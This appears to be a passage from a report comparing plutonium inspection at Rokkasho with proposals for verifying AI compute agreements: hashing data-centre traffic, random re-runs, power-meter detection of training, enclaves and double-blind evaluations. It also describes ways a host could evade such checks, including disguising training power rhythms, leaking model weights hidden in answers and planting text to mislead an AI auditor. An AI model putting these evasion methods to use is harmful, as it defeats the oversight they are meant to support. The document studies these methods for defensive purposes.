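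Re-running part of the work is one way around this. Baker and colleagues credit the idea of repeating random segments of training to earlier papers, including Shavit (2023). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart describe doing so in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak. They call such a facility "a tall order" but add that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in.

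The most complete plan for working on the host's premises is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in the United States. He assumes that the host and the inspector are hostile states with excellent hackers, and he published the draft so that specialists could find its mistakes.

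### From a fingerprint to a verdict

The plan relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can find a second file with the same hash, or recover a file from its hash except by guessing its contents. A host that hands over a hash therefore commits to the file's contents without revealing them.

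In Cankaya's design, an inspection works like this:

1. Small devices on the cables leading in and out of the host's AI computers hash all the data that passes.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data and a log of what each stretch of it represents.
3. Weeks or years later, the inspector picks some hashes at random.
4. The host feeds the matching data into a verification cluster, a small set of isolated computers in the same data centre. The cluster hashes the data again to confirm that nobody has changed it.
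5. The cluster re-runs the work. It might give the same model the same request, for instance, and check that the same answer comes out. Other software then checks whether the work broke any rules.
6. Only a verdict leaves. If all is well, it may be no more than a list of the hashes that passed.

The host fails the inspection if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false log, a technical fault or a lie about what the computers did.

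The inspector does not need to check much. If a share *p* of the recorded segments breaks the rules, one random pick misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* picks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of segments in violation and 300 picks, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance of finding a violation hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as that number is large. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of records are violations, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

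A violation that uses only 1% of a large data centre's work could still be serious. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of a year's work equals 4,000 chips running for three months, and Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips over several months as large-scale use. An inspector of a site this big would want the 3,200 picks, which would probably catch even 400 chips running for three months.

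The calculation also depends on a re-run always revealing a violation. If re-runs revealed violations only half the time, 300 picks would give the inspector a 78% chance of detecting one, and it would take about 600 to get back to 95%. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might fabricate records of training that never took place and still pass a partial re-run. They list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

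However, an inspector may not need a 95% chance of catching cheating. Cankaya reasons that a host which wants to stay in the agreement will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any chance above 10% is enough, and 11 picks would provide it. But nobody knows how a government weighs those losses and gains.

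### Work that nobody recorded

Random picks can test only what is in the records. If the host honestly records 90% of its computing and hides the other 10%, every pick will pass, whether there are 300 or 3 million.

Scher and Thiergart describe a remedy that resembles nuclear accounting. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies the register, and the two sides work out whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. Take 10,000 chips over a 30-day month:

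available: 10,000 × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

declared and verified: 7.0 million chip-hours

unaccounted for: 0.2 million chip-hours

The remainder is equivalent to about 280 chips running all month. As with plutonium, a gap need not mean wrongdoing, because chips stand idle, break down and wait for data. A dishonest host could also declare that a job took 100 chip-hours when efficient software needs 80, and use the other 20 for something else, much as JNFL could hide a loss of plutonium by exaggerating its measurement errors. To detect this, the inspector has to know how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem.

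An electricity meter offers a separate check. When thousands of chips train one model together, they work in repeated steps, and the site's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings from a site whose operator claimed only to be answering requests. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the meter took at least two readings a second.

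They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only wildly varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. In its strongest form, this disguise concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. These are good figures for such a cheap instrument, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for a real data centre.

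The inspector needs to re-run declared work as well as meter electricity use, because a meter cannot show that the declared work used the power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that the declared computation ran, and leaves checking this to other methods. Without them, a host could declare a harmless job, never run it and spend the electricity on a forbidden one. Re-running closes much of this gap, because the host could hardly have sent out the right answers without computing them.

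Cankaya and colleagues would control what leaves the data centre instead. They have designed, but not built, a device that would sit on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash the contents of the traffic, overwrite spare fields in which someone could hide a message, and send the data on at fixed times so that the timing carries no message either. The host could still do hidden work inside, but would have trouble getting the results out.

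The host would have to store everything that had passed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would be up to 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and they consider it a wasteful worst case.

One exit is hard to close, because the host can hide messages in the AI's ordinary answers. A re-run does not always reproduce an answer exactly, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and the host can use those differences as a code. The estimated leak is tiny, at 0.1 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). But a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

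200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would leak out in 200,000 seconds, or a little over two days. This assumes that every chip is busy and that the host controls every answer, so a real leak would be slower. Even at a hundredth of that rate, it would take less than eight months.

### The comparison with Rokkasho

AI researchers have borrowed a lot from nuclear inspection, but they do not appear to have written about the On-Site Laboratory. Cankaya's closest nuclear models are CIVET and TRIS, two systems for checking warheads. They analyse a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only whether it passes, because the full measurement could reveal how the weapon works. The following comparison with Rokkasho therefore has no support from the AI literature.

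| | Rokkasho | Proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Inspectors supply the vials and time their flights through JNFL's tubes | Inspectors' devices hash the data on the host's cables |
| Staff | IAEA analysts train and work under NMCC's safety rules | Host's representatives escort inspectors and check them as they leave |
| Instruments | The IAEA and NMCC share the main ones | Each side has its own computers, and their verdicts must agree |
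| Declaration before results | JNFL should declare before it learns the IAEA's result | Host hands over hashes before the inspector picks any |
| Outside cross-checks | Proficiency tests and comparison with Seibersdorf | A third party's computers repeat the work |
| Back-up | JNFL's own laboratory, with procedures unsettled in 2023 | Wait for repairs, or use a site shared by several data centres |

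The best argument for the comparison is that AI researchers have independently arrived at several of Rokkasho's solutions. A second network of sampling tubes was not feasible at Rokkasho, so inspectors put their own detectors on the operator's tubes. The AI designs similarly put inspectors' equipment on the host's cables. The LASCAR experts wanted inspectors to split the signal from an operator's instrument close to the detector. Cankaya's design splits the light in an optical fibre so that both sides receive the same data. He prefers a fused-glass splitter because an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

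The Rokkasho laboratory keeps expected answers, such as JNFL's declared figure, from whoever does the analysis, and Cankaya's verification cluster does the same. In the cluster, a simple computer that the inspector trusts sends the inputs, but not the host's claimed answer, to a powerful computer that nobody trusts. The powerful computer then has to do the calculation, because it has no claimed answer to copy.

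These parallels probably arise because in both cases the inspector works in the host's building, on material from the host's equipment, and has to reach a conclusion the host may dislike. At Rokkasho, a state, a company and an international agency have kept such an arrangement going for nearly 22 years. No AI design has a comparable record yet. The laboratory's workload has been light, and outsiders cannot check much of its independence, but its long operation is strong evidence that a joint laboratory on the host's premises can work.

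### Separate computers, but the same building

Ehinger and Johnson concluded in 2009 that each party should have its own systems wherever possible. This fits AI better than it fits a plutonium laboratory. Duplicating shielded cells would be very expensive, but a verification cluster may need only about three racks of computers, so giving each party its own would take little room. Authenticating a shared AI chip may be impossible. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without adding a component or changing its layout, which makes the alteration almost impossible to find.

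Cankaya therefore wants at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their results agree. The sets need different suppliers and hardware, and as little common software as possible, because identical machines could share a fault and agree on a wrong answer, as two laboratories using the same faulty spike would.

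*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals might share a monitoring device on each AI chip. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Or each bloc could make its own processor for the device. Every signal would pass through both processors, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been altered, testing one in every 1,000 devices made would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. These measures take time, and Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, so he would leave the AI chips as they are.

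In all of these designs, the inspector still depends on the host's building. Baker and colleagues imagine a verification cluster inside an outer room. The inspector supplies and secures the computers, while the host controls the room, blocks stray signals and makes sure that nobody leaves with a storage device. Cankaya says he does not yet know how to power the cluster securely. A data centre's owner could stop the analysis by cutting off the electricity, much as JNFL could stop most analysis at Rokkasho by switching off the fans.

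In both places, the host could also use equipment failures as an excuse for missing evidence. A jammed carrier at Rokkasho might be an accident or a way to lose an inconvenient sample. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine hardware failures a day at a site with 200,000 AI chips, and the host could invent a few more to explain missing answers. They propose looking for a suspicious failure rate, and inspectors could notice staged jams the same way.

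AI verification has a clear advantage over the Rokkasho arrangement in the timing of declarations. At Rokkasho, the operator might see the sampling schedule before it declares what is in the tanks. A hash of the AI data removes this danger because, once the inspector has it, the host cannot change the data without detection, however much warning it gets.

Stored data also stays available, unlike the solution in a running plant's tanks, so an inspector can wait for a broken verification cluster to be repaired if the host preserves its records. A back-up is therefore less urgent, but choosing one involves the same decision as between the on-site laboratory at Rokkasho and the central one at Seibersdorf. A shared site would be easier to protect than a cluster in every data centre because there would be fewer rooms to guard, but sensitive data would have to leave the host's premises to reach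 it. Cankaya leans towards keeping the data on the premises but leaves the question open.

### Where data is unlike plutonium

The most important difference is how much the host exposes by providing a sample. A 10 ml vial with 200 g of plutonium per litre contains 2 g, far less than a bomb requires. The IAEA is also allowed to know the concentration, since the analysis is meant to measure it. But to re-run a single answer from an AI model, the verification cluster needs all the model's weights. Checking only one request in a million doesn't reduce the exposure, because the cluster still holds the full terabyte of weights and one leak could expose the whole model.

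Cankaya therefore sets a much stricter standard for the verification cluster than for the host's main computers. He thinks even a few leaked bits could matter there, because the cluster contains devices the inspector controls. This makes an AI inspection closer to checking a warhead than to measuring plutonium. Arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics for warhead inspections that both sides trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

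*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) limits the answers an inspector can receive. The inspector puts questions to an AI auditor, which reads the host's private files inside a protected part of a computer. As Cankaya describes it, the auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so 1,000 questions would reveal no more than 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. That is a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights, but an inspector could still extract a 256-bit password with 256 true-or-false questions. The parties would therefore have to restrict what the inspector may ask as well as how often. The host might also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor.

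A second difference is that data can be copied perfectly. A careful material balance may reveal a theft of plutonium because less remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. A balance of the kind used at Rokkasho therefore cannot show that a model has stayed in one place.

Copying helps the inspector in other ways. Three clusters can work on identical data, whereas two vials from the same tank always differ slightly. Unlike a liquid sample, data does not evaporate or need mixing. Inspectors can recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to evade future tests as well as present ones.

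Analysts can check a plutonium sample's isotopes against the fuel it supposedly came from, but computation leaves no equivalent evidence. Once a chip has finished a job and overwritten its memory, nothing in it shows what the job was. If the monitoring devices fail for a week, the inspector may never learn what the chips did that week. At a reprocessing plant, plutonium removed during a similar gap would still be missing at the next stocktaking.

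A memory challenge is the closest equivalent to a stocktaking for computers. The inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then demands pieces of it at short notice. If the host has kept something else there, it has to fetch the missing pieces from another device, which causes a detectable delay. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has done early experiments. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone. Even if this were possible, the inspector would learn only what is in the memory at the time of the test.

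### When a re-run does not match

Two honest runs of the same AI calculation can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Starting from the left, it gets

1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00

1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which again rounds to 1.00

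If it adds the small numbers first, it gets

0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008

1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01

AI chips do billions of such additions, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Most of the resulting differences are harmless, but occasionally one changes the next word of an answer and all the text that follows.

Nuclear inspectors accept small mismatches and investigate only when a difference is too large to be due to chance. Tolerance is more dangerous for AI, because a host could use the permitted differences to smuggle out a model in the model's answers.

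Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests handled together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Software can then imitate the original chip's arithmetic exactly. He has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and did not try to make the imitation fast. If the method works at full scale, the inspector can insist on a perfect match, which would remove the largest leak.

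Even then, some re-runs will fail for innocent reasons, such as a faulty chip or a bug in the inspector's software. Inspectors would soon wreck the agreement if they treated every failure as cheating, but they can't accept every excuse and still deter cheating. The IAEA can set its limits from more than 30 years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. AI inspectors have no such history, and Cankaya says they would have to learn what normal errors look like before relying on the system.

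Mathematics might eventually make the verification cluster unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can demonstrate that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. According to Cankaya, researchers have produced such a proof for a model of 13 billion weights processing 2,048 tokens, and it took one AI chip 803 seconds. At that speed, 300 random checks would occupy the chip for

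300 × 803 seconds ≈ 2.8 days

That is practical, but leading models are far larger. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they do not exactly match the original calculation unless they reproduce its rounding. Cankaya keeps them as a second choice until they improve.

### What had been tried by December 2026

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a modest working example of analysis on the host's own computers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare evaluating a model to an exam. A model's score means little if the questions were in its training data, so evaluators want to keep their questions from the developer, and the developer does not want to hand over the model's weights.

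The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides could trust it. Each chip signs messages with a secret number that the manufacturer put into it. When the enclave starts, it hashes its loaded software and signs the result. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects before sending in its secrets. In the general scheme, no code runs until both sides have approved it. At the end, the enclave releases the results and shuts down.

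Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its lighter models, which ran on a single Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of AVERI, an institute for auditing AI, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. An earlier trial, in 2024, involved the British institute and the developer Anthropic, but it used an old public model and five rows of data, so neither side risked much.

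The pilot was an advance on that trial, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. Some of the model's code remained closed to inspection because rewriting it would have taken too much work, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google, and eight work for OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the test.

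That level of trust may be reasonable for keeping exam questions out of a training set, but it would not satisfy rival states. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind, and the pilot relied on Intel's technology. An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding, and an inspector would fear that they might if both belonged to the same country.

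Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews delayed them more than the technology did. They cite an overhead of less than 5% for the encryption. At Rokkasho and Sellafield, the paperwork for a pipe or a glove-box floor could likewise take months. Larger models will be harder to examine because they need many chips, and the enclave would have to extend across all of them.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that gives outside evaluators signals from inside a model, which may reveal abilities the model does not show in its answers. The design keeps the weights hidden and limits what the evaluators can take out.

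*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods for overseeing AI, from those already in use to pure speculation. The ones that treaties need most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training, were the least mature. Built-in meters might take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari thinks inspectors should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does, rather than wait for tamper-proof equipment. That makes the off-the-shelf approach more attractive, but Cankaya's system is still only a design, and nobody has tested it against attacks in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing schemes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, since they require no new technology.

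The rules now in force require much less than any of these designs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They write that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, offers a matrix for weighing the security risks of different kinds of access.

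Governments have begun to require or encourage outside scrutiny. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine companies that break the rules. In the United States, six companies joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither report says whether the outsiders will analyse models on the companies' premises, whose computers they will use, or who will control what they take away.
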